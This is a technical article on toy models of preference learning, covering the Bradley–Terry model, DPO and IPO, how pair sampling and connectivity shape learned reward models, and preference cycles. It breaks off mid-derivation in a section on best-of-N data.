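# Toy models of preference learning: how reward models generalise from comparisons

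## What a toy model of preference learning consists of

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that estimates how good things are from records of which of two things somebody preferred. People have long used it to rank sports players and to analyse votes and psychological tests, and it is now a standard stage in training language models. Developers show raters pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit a function, called the reward model, that gives any response a single score. Further training then shifts the language model towards responses with high scores, most of which no rater saw.

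It is hard to check how a reward model generalises with a real language model, because nobody knows the true value of every response. A toy model of preference learning makes the problem small enough for a researcher to assign every response a value. The researcher then generates comparisons from these values by a fixed rule, fits a reward to the comparisons, and checks how it differs from the assigned values.

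### Why raters compare instead of writing or grading

Language models first learn to predict text, then to imitate answers that people have written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes two limits of imitation: good written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is no single correct answer to copy. Comparing two candidates is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that the same is true for AI judges, which many projects now use in place of people.

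The survey gives a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, but the record contains no reason. The second answer was more accurate, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the data can't be used to tell which of these explains the preference. Being preferred also doesn't show that a response is right because, as Lambert points out, both responses in a pair may be wrong, and the label then marks the less bad one.

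Comparisons are only one part of current training. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert places preference tuning alongside imitation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for example whether a mathematical answer is correct. Preference tuning is used for what a program cannot check.

Developers usually build a reward model from a trained language model by replacing its next-word prediction layer with a small layer that outputs one number. The network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of that list. So even a large reward model ends in a linear formula, which is one reason to start with linear toy models.

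### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To get from "A beat B" to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Give each response a positive strength, and let A beat B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for fitting, so write each one as the exponential of an unrestricted score r. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

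P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores is left.

Take three responses to one prompt, with true utilities 0, 1 and 2.

| Pair | Gap in utility | Probability that the better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
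| 2 against 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 against 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

Adding 5 to every utility makes the responses worth 5, 6 and 7 but leaves the gaps between them, and so every probability in the table, unchanged. No number of comparisons could distinguish the two sets of utilities. Doubling the utilities increases the gaps to 2 and 4, which raises the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.98. Under Bradley–Terry noise, comparisons therefore determine the unit of the utility scale but not its zero. Each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.72.

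The zero point of the reward scale can differ from prompt to prompt. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as an equivalence between reward functions. A score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another is therefore no reason to call the first response better.

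Fitting is by maximum likelihood. The model gives each recorded comparison the probability σ(margin), where the margin is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. Multiply these probabilities over the dataset, take the logarithm, change the sign so that lower is better, and average:

loss = average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 for a pair with margin 0, 0.31 for a margin of 1, 0.13 for a margin of 2, and 1.31 for a margin of −1, where the model orders the pair wrongly. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − σ(margin)). Its size is 0.73 at a margin of −1 and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so training changes the parameters most in response to pairs that the model orders wrongly and very little in response to pairs that it already orders correctly with confidence.

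Suppose next that the score is linear: r = w · φ, where φ is the list of a response's features and w the list of weights to learn. The margin becomes

w · φ(preferred) − w · φ(rejected) = w · d, with d = φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)

and the loss is the average of −log σ(w · d). This is ordinary logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the feature difference d as its input and no intercept. The intercept drops out because any constant added to both scores cancels. A model with a separate score for every response is a special case, in which each response has one feature of its own that is 1 for that response and 0 for all others.

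The reduction makes some properties of reward models easy to see. If both responses in every pair are in English, the feature "is in English" always has difference zero, so the data provide no information about its weight. If the preferred response is always both more accurate and longer, d is positive for both features. Starting from w = 0, the first training step moves w in the direction of the average d, so it raises the weight on length even if the raters cared only about accuracy. In that case length is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with preference in the training data but does not determine true utility.

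### How DPO does without a separate reward model

The usual pipeline uses the reward model as a target. It searches for the language model p with the highest average reward, less a penalty for moving away from a reference model p₀, normally the same language model as it stood before preference training:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, KL divergence a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution:

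p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Calculating Z(x) requires a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive for a language model, and so the formula by itself is of little practical use.

Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

and the expensive term depends on the prompt alone. It is exactly the kind of constant that Bradley–Terry probabilities ignore. Put this expression into the loss, and Z(x) cancels between the two responses:

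loss = average of −log σ( β log[p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model trains directly on the comparisons. Its implicit reward for a response is β log(p/p₀), which measures how much more probable the response is under the model being trained (p) than under the reference model (p₀).

If p₀ gives each of the three earlier responses a probability of one third and β is 1, the best p gives them 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the implicit rewards are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. These are the utilities 0, 1 and 2 with 1.31 subtracted from each, so the differences between them are preserved. With β at 0.1, the penalty for moving away from p₀ is smaller, and the same gap of 1 in utility multiplies the odds between two responses by e^10, about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward compatible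 with the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent of this form for some p, though a particular network may not be able to represent that p.

The 2023 DPO experiments used language models of up to 6 billion parameters, and DPO did at least as well as the older pipeline on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue. According to Lambert, DPO spread only after later teams found that it needed a lower learning rate, with Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 among the first widely noticed models. For the theory of generalisation, the main point is that DPO changes the functions the learner can use but keeps the Bradley–Terry model of the rater.

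### Where the comparison models came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of comparative judgement in 1927. In his model, the judge's impression of each item is the item's true value plus Gaussian noise, and the judge picks the item with the stronger impression. Shortly afterwards, Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula, for use in tournaments. He called its parameters *Spielstärken* (playing strengths). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces the name to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who independently rediscovered the formula in 1952.

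Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry model in 1959 from the axiom that the relative chance of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. The model is therefore also called Bradley–Terry–Luce, a name common in work on language models.

Replacing Thurstone's Gaussian noise with noise from a double-exponential (Gumbel) distribution gives exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 study by Stern suggesting that the choice between the two families matters little in applications. Their probabilities are close at moderate gaps. If the Gaussian version is scaled to match Bradley–Terry's 0.73 at a gap of 1, it gives 0.89 at a gap of 2, where Bradley–Terry gives 0.88. The tails differ more. At a gap of 4, the worse response wins 1.8% of the time under Bradley–Terry and about 0.7% under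 the Gaussian version.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought preference learning into modern AI training. The team fitted neural networks to comparisons between clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. Raters compared a few hundred to a few thousand pairs per task. The team also used a synthetic rater, a few lines of code that always preferred the clip with the higher score in the underlying game. Because they knew the true utility in those runs, they could measure how much of it they lost by using the learned reward, as in a toy model. According to Lambert, most preference tuning still uses the Bradley–Terry model, though it is now applied to language models instead of programs that play Atari.

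### The six choices

An author who builds a toy model has to settle six things, and most disagreements between toy results come down to one of them.

A toy model starts with a set of responses. The smallest models have a few named items and no features. Larger ones describe each response by a list of numerical features, often Gaussian because that makes averages easy to calculate. For example, the simulation in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) draws each response's utility from a standard normal distribution, then uses it to generate "core" features, which carry the real information about quality, and spurious ones. One parameter sets how closely the spurious features track utility, and another sets how strongly their noise correlates with the noise in the core features.

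The true utility may be a table, as with 0, 1 and 2 above, a weighted sum of causal features, or a random draw, as in *Selective Tie Learning*. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) leave it out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, arguing that the people and AI systems that label comparisons need not have an underlying score. They start with the distribution of labelled pairs and define the preference for y over y′ as the share of comparisons between the two that y wins. Any claim that a score function reproduces those shares then needs proof.

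The third component is the rule that produces the labels. A noiseless rule, like the synthetic rater of Christiano and colleagues, always picks the response with the higher utility, so its labels show which response is better but not by how much. Under Bradley–Terry noise, labels are less consistent for close pairs than for distant ones, so how often they disagree shows how far apart two responses are. For their human raters, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which leaves a 5% chance of the wrong label even when the gap is enormous.

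The third common rule mixes groups of raters who have different utilities. Each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, and the overall probability is the average across groups, weighted by size. If half the raters see a utility gap of 4 between two responses and the other half see no difference, the first response wins 74% of the time. A single population with a gap of 1 would give 73%, so the win rate for that one pair can't show whether the raters are divided or all share a mild preference.

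A toy model also needs a rule for choosing which pairs to compare. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that comparing every pair requires too many comparisons when there are many items, so theorists usually assume a sparse set of pairs that still links all items, directly or through others. They also point to a less obvious assumption, that the choice of pairs does not depend on how good the items are, which real pipelines often violate. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs for which predictions varied most across several copies of their reward model, and found that this made the results worse on some tasks.

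The fifth choice is the set of functions available to the learner: a separate score for each response, a weighted sum of features, a neural network, or, in DPO, a language model's own probabilities. The narrower the set, the more the learner has to generalise from one response to another, which can make its predictions better or worse. Even a separate score for each response is a restriction, because ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own win probability, and the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters to fit them. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data.

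### Accuracy and the response ranked first

The last choice is how to measure success, which can reverse a conclusion. The most common measure is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons, drawn the same way as the training comparisons, that the reward model orders correctly. When labels are noisy, the highest achievable accuracy is below 100%. In the example with utilities 0, 1 and 2, with each pair equally frequent, the true utility agrees with only 78% of the labels. Raters choose the lower-utility option in the other 22%, so a reward model that scores 78% is perfect by this measure.

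A more serious problem is that accuracy is an average over pairs, while a reward model is often used to pick a single response, the one it ranks first. Best-of-N selection, for example, draws N responses and keeps the one that scores highest. A reward model could order 99 of 100 responses perfectly but rank the worst one first. It would get only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrong, so its accuracy against noiseless labels would be 98%, but it would select the worst response. A reward model that ranked the best response first and the other 99 at random would have an accuracy of about 51% but would select the best response.

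These cases are extreme, and errors in practice are less neatly arranged, but they show that neither number determines the other. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture for his course, calls the accuracy of a reward model on benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy", because developers train the model to classify preferences but their goal is a better language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends looking at held-out accuracy together with calibration (whether preferences predicted with 73% probability occur 73% of the time) and the behaviour of the trained system. In a toy model, one can also measure the true utility of whatever the learned reward selects, which matters most and can't be measured in real projects.

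### What a toy model is for

The simplest use of a toy model is to show that a failure is possible, and a single case is enough for this, however artificial. The example of 100 responses above refutes the claim that high accuracy guarantees a good selection, so no experiment on a large model is needed to refute it. Such a case cannot show how often the failure occurs in practice.

A toy model can also isolate the cause of a bias. When a real reward model favours long answers, the raters may like length, length may correlate with quality in the data, or the training method may cause the bias. In *Selective Tie Learning*, the labels depend only on utility, so if the learned reward still gives weight to the spurious features, the raters' tastes cannot be the explanation. Varying the two parameters separately then shows which correlation is responsible.

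Finally, a toy model can predict what would change the outcome, and experiments can refute that prediction. The same work builds artificial ties by copying the core features of a preferred response and swapping in the spurious features of another response drawn at random. A linear model can score a large number of such pairs equally only if it puts zero weight on the features that differ, so training on ties should weaken the shortcut. This argument may not hold for a neural network, so *Selective Tie Learning* uses the same artificial distribution for its log-linear and neural experiments. A difference in their results could then be attributed to the learner rather than the data.

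## A separate score for every response: what comparisons determine

The simplest learner fits a separate score to each of a finite list of responses to one prompt. It uses no features, so what it learns about one response affects the score of another only through the comparisons that link them. Neural reward models work differently, but this setup shows how much information comparisons contain. Because there are no features, any errors in the learned scores come from the comparisons or from the Bradley–Terry model.

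Take two responses, A and B. Raters compare them four times and prefer A three times. Writing g for the gap r(A) − r(B), the loss is

loss = −¼ [3 log σ(g) + log σ(−g)]

The slope of the loss is σ(g) − ¾, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = ¾, which gives g = ln 3, about 1.10. The fitted model predicts that A wins 75% of the time, the same share as in the data. Four comparisons are weak evidence, though. If A and B were equally good, A would still win at least three of the four 31% of the time, and the standard error of the gap is about 1.15, larger than the gap itself. If A had won 300 of 400, the fitted gap would be the same but its standard error would be 0.12, so a developer who keeps only the scores can't tell the two cases apart.

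### When one score per response is enough

With three or more responses, the gaps also have to be consistent with one another. Pukdee and colleagues work out when this is possible. Let P(y, y′) be the probability that a comparison drawn from the data has y as the winner and y′ as the loser. The share of their meetings that y wins is then

ω(y over y′) = P(y, y′) / (P(y, y′) + P(y′, y))

They call the full set of these shares the conditional preference distribution. It has no entry for a pair that never occurs in the data.

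A Bradley–Terry model can represent this distribution if some set of scores gives ω = σ(gap) for every pair that occurs. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such scores exist exactly when each response has a positive number h with

P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

The left side is the odds that y beats y′. Under Bradley–Terry these odds are e^(r(y) − r(y′)), so h = e^r satisfies the equation. Conversely, if h satisfies the equation, then r = log h gives the scores.

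The odds must therefore multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 5 to 1, then A must beat C at 15 to 1, or 94% of the time. If A in fact beats C 85% of the time, no scores fit all three pairs, so the model is misspecified even though the majority preference in each pair fits the order A, B, C.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of producing data that always meets the condition. Suppose a developer draws the preferred response from one distribution, p₊, and independently draws the rejected response from another, p₋. The Bradley–Terry model then holds, with the score

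r(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) )

For example, let p₊ produce A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let p₋ produce them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The scores are then 1.10, 0 and −1.61. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B, 5 to 1 for B over C and 15 to 1 for A over C, as in the chain above. A weaker converse also holds. For any preferences that Bradley–Terry can represent, some pair of independent distributions would produce them, though the real data may have come about differently.

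Some developers build comparisons this way, with one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. A Bradley–Terry model can then fit the data perfectly, but the score it gives a response measures how much more likely the good generator is than the bad one to produce that response. If the good generator also tends to write longer answers, longer answers will get higher scores, and developers can't detect this from the quality of the fit. The two responses are not independent when a developer makes the preferred one by editing the rejected one, because they then resemble each other. Pukdee and colleagues give this as a case in which the Bradley–Terry model may be misspecified.

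### Scores that run off to infinity

The numbers h must be positive and finite, so they cannot represent one response always beating another, which often happens in small samples. If a third response, C, is compared with B once and wins, the loss on that comparison is −log σ(r(C) − r(B)), which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting score for C is infinite. C therefore ranks above A, although nobody compared the two and A has three wins to C's one.

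The same thing happens whenever a group of responses has won against the rest and never lost to them. Raising every score in the group by the same amount always lowers the loss, so no finite scores minimise it. The best-fitting scores are finite and unique only if, however the responses are split into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. In many language-model datasets, raters judge each pair only once, so fitting a separate score to each response would make every gap infinite.

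Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use a slightly larger example to explain a problem in real training. Their three responses have true utilities 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between responses 1 and 2 but only one between responses 1 and 3. Whichever response wins that single comparison, the fitted gap between responses 1 and 3 is infinite, although the true gap is 1. Response 3 wins with probability 0.27, which puts its score above response 1's, so a system that picks the highest score picks a response worth 0. The other 1,000 comparisons don't help, because none of them involves response 3.

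This result is compatible with the standard one, which Zhu and colleagues also state, that the fitted scores converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The standard result holds the probability of choosing each pair fixed, whereas Zhu and colleagues make the rare pair rarer as the dataset grows, giving it a 1 in n chance of being chosen for each of n comparisons. The pair then appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets, and the wrong response wins 27% of those single comparisons, so both happen in about 10% of datasets. Their theorem states that, for any n above 500, there is a probability of at least 0.09 that the loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The design imitates a dataset with about as many responses as comparisons, in which some responses hardly appear.

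They offer this as an explanation for a 2022 observation that a reward model's loss on held-out data can get worse after a single pass through the training data. Their remedy is to move every label, at each pass, from 0 or 1 towards the probability that the model currently predicts. Scores start out equal, so the prediction for a pair that occurs once is still close to 50%, and the label moves towards that value before the scores have changed much. For frequent pairs, the gap between the scores changes quickly and ends up close to the true gap. In the 2024 experiments, this method did better than ordinary training, both on small problems like this one and with neural networks.

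An older trick is to add imaginary comparisons. If each side of every compared pair gets one extra win, A's record against B becomes 4 to 2 and C's becomes 2 to 1. Both gaps are then ln 2, or 0.69, so A and C tie. With half an extra win instead, C's gap is 1.10 and A's is 0.85, which puts C ahead again. The data don't determine which is right. Any method that makes the scores finite adds an assumption about how much to trust a single comparison.

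### Preferences without noise

More data fix the problem only if raters are sometimes inconsistent. If everybody always prefers A to B, the gap between the two scores is infinite however many comparisons there are. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues listed replacing pairwise preferences with a score for each response as one of two approximations behind the usual training pipeline. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises their concern that DPO may end up giving all the probability to one response because it lacks a separately trained reward model, which tends to keep scores moderate in practice.

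The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't prevent this. In DPO the gap in implicit reward is β times a difference of log probabilities. For the gap to be infinite, the probability of the rejected response must go to zero, whether β is 0.01 or 100. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes the more general point that once the gap in reward is infinite, the language model overfits however strong the penalty is.

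Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative called identity policy optimisation (IPO), which rewards a response with its probability of winning instead of a Bradley–Terry score. It compares responses from the model being trained, p, with opponents from a fixed distribution μ, and the best p is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(W(y)/β)

where W(y) is the average probability that y beats an opponent drawn from μ. This average can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has something finite to work against. Suppose A always beats B, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, opponents come equally from both, and β is 1. If a response ties with itself, W is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the best p gives A a probability of 0.62. DPO trained to the end would give A a probability of 1.

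The IPO loss subtracts log(p/p₀) for the rejected response from log(p/p₀) for the preferred one, and squares the distance between the result and a target of 1/(2β). When β is 1, the target is 0.5, the log of the odds 0.62 to 0.38. Even with a finite target for each pair, training can still harm abilities that the comparisons don't cover. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that both DPO and IPO, trained on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, made models significantly worse at unrelated tests of common sense and mathematics.

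### How margin and connectivity limit the error

Suppose now that the true scores are finite and the Bradley–Terry model holds. Pukdee and colleagues ask how accurately a finite sample recovers the ordering, and their answer depends on two quantities.

Whether a reward model ranks two responses correctly depends partly on the true margin, which is the difference between their true scores. If the margin is 2, the fitted gap can be off by 1.9 in either direction and still have the right sign. If the margin is 0.1, an error of 0.2 may reverse the order. A reward model is therefore more likely to misrank pairs with small margins.

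The other is connectivity, which limits how far errors can grow between the pairs raters compared and the pairs on which the model will be used. Take any two score functions f and g that the learner could choose. Measure how much their predicted gaps differ on the training pairs, and divide by how much f and g differ across the test responses:

λ = smallest value, over all f and g, of (average of (gap under f − gap under g)² on training pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses)

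If two functions agree on every training pair but disagree on the test responses, λ is zero and we can't tell which is right from any amount of data of this kind. When each response has a separate score and the test distribution is uniform, λ can be computed from a graph with a point for each response and a line for each compared pair, weighted by how often the pair occurs. λ is the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how hard it is to cut the graph in two.

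For three responses compared equally often, λ is 3. If one pair is compared ten times as often as each of the others, λ falls to 0.75. In Zhu and colleagues' example, with 1,000 comparisons of one pair and a single comparison of another, λ is about 0.0045.

The theorem bounds the average squared error in the fitted margins, up to a constant, by

(1/λ) · (1/c) · (R + M √(log(2/δ)/n))

Here n is the number of comparisons, δ is the chance that the bound fails, R measures how flexible the learner's functions are, and M is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The factor 1/λ converts errors on training pairs into errors on test pairs. The factor 1/c appears because a nearly optimal loss implies a nearly correct gap only where the loss curve bends, and the curve hardly bends at large gaps.

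The proof assumes that all scores lie between −B and B, and takes c = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)). The value of 1/c is about 10 when B = 1 and about 22,000 when B = 5. The bound therefore becomes useless as B grows, so it offers no protection against the infinite scores in the earlier examples.

To get from errors to accuracy, choose any threshold k. The fitted order can be wrong only for pairs with a true margin below k or an error of at least k, which gives

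accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with true margin at least k) − D · (error terms) / (k² λ)

for some constant D. A high threshold makes large errors rare but leaves fewer pairs above it, so the best k depends on the data. With its unspecified constants the formula can't predict the accuracy of an actual reward model, but it does predict what should help.

Pukdee and colleagues tested these predictions on an artificial problem with 16 items and a small neural network, where they knew every true score. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy most when comparisons were few. When they varied how good the rejected responses were, estimated connectivity ranged from almost 4, with rejected responses chosen almost uniformly, to 0.006, with nearly all of them scoring high. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.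 Choosing pairs to increase connectivity helped only where the margins were already large enough.

### The test on Llama embeddings

The same team also tested a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They froze its weights and trained only the final linear layer, which outputs the score. For such a learner, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the feature differences in training with those in the test. They trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested every version on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and responses, with labels from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2.

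| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit, has the smallest margins but beats HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF by about four points. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity with the test pairs, since the other two datasets concentrate on safety. UltraFeedback, which has large margins and the second-highest connectivity, does best.

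The pattern fits the theory, but there are only four datasets, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because its training and test pairs come from the same source. Both measures predict higher accuracy for HH-RLHF than for PKU-SafeRLHF, yet its accuracy is slightly lower, by about as much as chance could explain. Connectivity is 1 by definition when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but the value listed for UltraFeedback is 0.0009, below SHP's. The smallest eigenvalue is hard to estimate with thousands of features and 10,000 pairs, so the connectivity values are probably best read as a rough ranking. The test labels came from a reward model that scores each response separately, so they are always consistent with some ranking, and the test can't show what happens when preferences don't fit one.

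### What the fit recovers when no scores are right

When no scores reproduce the preferences, training still produces some. Pukdee and colleagues show which ones by rearranging the loss. Group the comparisons by pair, ignoring who won. Let q be the share of the dataset that a pair makes up, ω the share of its comparisons that y wins, and g the fitted gap between y and y′. The pair contributes

q · [−ω log σ(g) − (1 − ω) log σ(−g)]

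The bracket is the cross-entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability ω and one that lands heads with probability σ(g). Cross-entropy always splits into the entropy of the real coin, which doesn't depend on the scores, and the KL divergence from the real coin to the predicted one. Summing over pairs gives

loss = constant + Σ q · KL(ω ‖ σ(g))

KL divergence is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the true scores therefore make every term zero, and training with unlimited data recovers every preference that the dataset covers. If the model is wrong, training finds the Bradley–Terry predictions closest to the real preferences. Which predictions are closest depends on the weights q, so changing how often each pair occurs can change the learned scores even if every preference stays the same.

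The clearest example is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. Multiplying the odds of A over B by the odds of B over C gives 16 to 1 in favour of A over C, but the odds in the data are 1 to 4. If all pairs occur equally often, each response wins 80% of the time against one of the others and 20% against the other, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

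If the A–B pair occurs ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the scores at the population optimum are 0.57 for A, 0 for C and −0.57 for B.

| Preference | True share | Fitted, equal sampling | Fitted, A–B ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 50% | 76% |
| B over C | 80% | 50% | 36% |
| C over A | 80% | 50% | 36% |

The fitted order is A, C, B, which contradicts two of the three majorities. To see why, set the slope of the loss to zero. For each response i this gives

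Σⱼ qᵢⱼ [σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − ωᵢⱼ] = 0

so at the optimum every response wins exactly as often in the model's predictions as it does in the data. Out of 12 comparisons, A wins 8.2 on average, nearly all of them against B, and B wins 2.8. C takes part in only two comparisons and wins one of them. A half-and-half record against one strong and one weak opponent puts C in the middle, and the totals contain nothing about which opponent it beat.

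Held-out accuracy barely reveals the problem. The fitted order agrees with 70% of the labels on pairs drawn as in training, but with only 40% when all three pairs are equally common, which is worse than guessing. Even on the training distribution, the order A, B, C would be more accurate, agreeing with 75% of the labels. The logistic loss rewards good probabilities, and when no scores can reproduce the true probabilities, the scores that come closest may not give the best ranking.

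Pukdee and colleagues use the same property to add cycles without changing the optimal scores. They start with preferences that follow Bradley–Terry and add wins around loops of three responses, so that each response gains as many wins against one neighbour as it loses against the other and its total stays the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were about as close to the intended ones with the loops (typical error 0.07) as without them (0.10). But the predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the loops and 2.8 without them. A developer therefore can't find cycles by inspecting the scores. Comparing predicted and observed win rates for each pair would reveal them, but this requires several judgements of the same pair. Mixing raters who have different utilities is another source of misspecification.

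### Scoring pairs instead of responses

One remedy is a general preference model, which takes the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability that one beats the other, instead of scoring each response separately. Without further restrictions, it can fit any set of win rates, including the cycle. Given enough comparisons of each pair, it would learn 80% for all three, even if some pairs occurred more often than others. But it has to learn each win rate separately, and 100 responses form 4,950 pairs.

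When a table of win rates contains a cycle, no response in the cycle is best, so the table also doesn't determine what to train the language model towards. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) describe a family of game-theoretic methods that look for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the 80% cycle, the mixture is one third each of A, B and C.

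IPO avoids the problem by fixing the opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses it using a general matrix of win rates, which allows cycles. The formula for the best p separates the influence of the opponents from that of the reference model. Giving up scores doesn't by itself remove the dependence on sampling. In the cycle, if opponents are drawn equally from A, B and C, every response wins half the time and training changes nothing. If 80% of the opponents are B and 10% each are A and C, A's average win rate is 0.71 and C's is 0.29, so training favours A.

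A stronger reason for keeping scores is that they let a learner pool evidence. If A has often beaten B and B has often beaten C, a scalar reward model can infer that A is better than C without having seen that pair. An unrestricted table can't. Formenti and colleagues work out how much this is worth in a toy example with K responses and n judgements of every pair. They assume that a scalar reward really exists and that win rates depend on it linearly:

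P(i beats j) = ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ

The general estimator uses the observed win rate of each pair. The reward estimator gives each response the sum of its observed win rates minus one half, divided by K, and then predicts win rates from the differences. Both are correct on average, but the reward estimator uses all K − 1 comparisons involving a response, where the general one uses only those between the two in question. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

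general: √( log(K(K−1)/δ) / (2n) )

reward: √( 2(K−1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²) )

For 10 responses, 100 judgements per pair and δ = 0.05, the limits are 0.19 and 0.10. For 100 responses, they are 0.25 and 0.04. The ratio of the first limit to the second grows roughly with the square root of K, the number of responses. Formenti and colleagues give this as a reason why general preference models may be easier to exploit, since a system that searches for high-rated responses benefits from the largest errors.

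They call the argument heuristic. It compares upper bounds, which needn't match the actual errors, and it uses a linear rule in place of the logistic one. Most importantly, it assumes that a scalar reward exists, which is the point in dispute. On the 80% cycle, the reward estimator predicts 50% for every pair, an error of 0.3 that does not shrink with more data. The upper bound on the general estimator's error, again with δ at 0.05, falls below 0.3 at 27 judgements per pair. So the better choice depends on how strong the cycles are and how often raters judge the same pair. With one judgement per pair, even a strongly cyclic preference would be hard to tell from noise.

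Neural preference models also make better use of comparisons than the unrestricted table, because they share parameters across pairs and can apply what they learn from one pair to similar ones. Their errors are still considerable. Formenti and colleagues trained five such models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, using a language model as the judge. The models' average prediction disagreed with the judge on 24% of unseen comparisons, and on 41% of the tenth where the models differed most. This is evidence that limited data leave many preferences poorly determined, but not that scalar reward models trained on the same comparisons would do better.

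## How the choice of pairs changes the learned reward

In the 80% cycle, comparing A with B more often than the other pairs was enough to change the learned ranking. Developers building a dataset make similar choices when they decide which responses to generate and which to pair. Keeping the true utility fixed and changing only the pairs isolates the effect of these choices.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies how the choice of pairs changes the learned reward under a common method of collecting preference data. For each prompt, a language model writes N responses, a judge picks the best one, and the developer records it as preferred over some other response. The theory assumes that the judge always picks the response with the highest true utility and that no two responses tie.

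### The best of N against an independent draw

In the version that is easiest to analyse, the rejected response is a fresh draw, independent of the N candidates. Each response has a quality rank u, the share of the language model's responses that are worse, so a response with rank 0.8 is better than 80% of them. If every individual response is rare, the ranks of random draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1. The probability that all N candidates rank below u is u^N, and differentiating this gives the density of the best candidate's rank, N u^(N−1).

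The chosen and rejected responses are independent, so the score is again the log of the ratio between the two densities:

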